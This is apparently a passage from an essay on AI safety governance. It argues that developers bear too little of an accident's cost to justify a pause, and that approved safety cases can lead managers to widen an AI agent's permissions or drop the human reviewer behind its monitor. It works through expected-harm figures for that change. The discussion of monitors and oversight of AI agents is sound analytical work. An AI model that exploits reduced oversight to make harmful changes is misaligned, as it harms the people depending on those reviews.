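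The company that pays for a pause is often not the one that an accident would harm. Suppose a pause costs a developer $100 million and lowers the chance of a $20 billion accident by one percentage point. The expected saving is $200 million, so the pause is worth it overall. But if the developer would pay only a tenth of the damage, its own expected saving is $20 million, and on financial grounds it should carry on. The security researcher Sean Heelan, quoted by thezvi, objected to OpenAI's apparent assumption that its training must go ahead while it tries to minimise incidents. He thinks a laboratory should train only if it can guarantee not to interfere with other people's systems, and that the difficulty of giving that guarantee is the laboratory's problem.

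Safety cases can also create false confidence. Once a safety case is approved, managers may be more willing to widen an agent's permissions or reduce the number of reviewers, even though the case assumed the original permissions and reviewers. Suppose the record of the shop's monitor looks so good that the manager removes the human reviewer. The expected number of harmful changes then rises from one in ten years to two a year (1,000 × 0.02 × 0.10), even though the agent has not changed.
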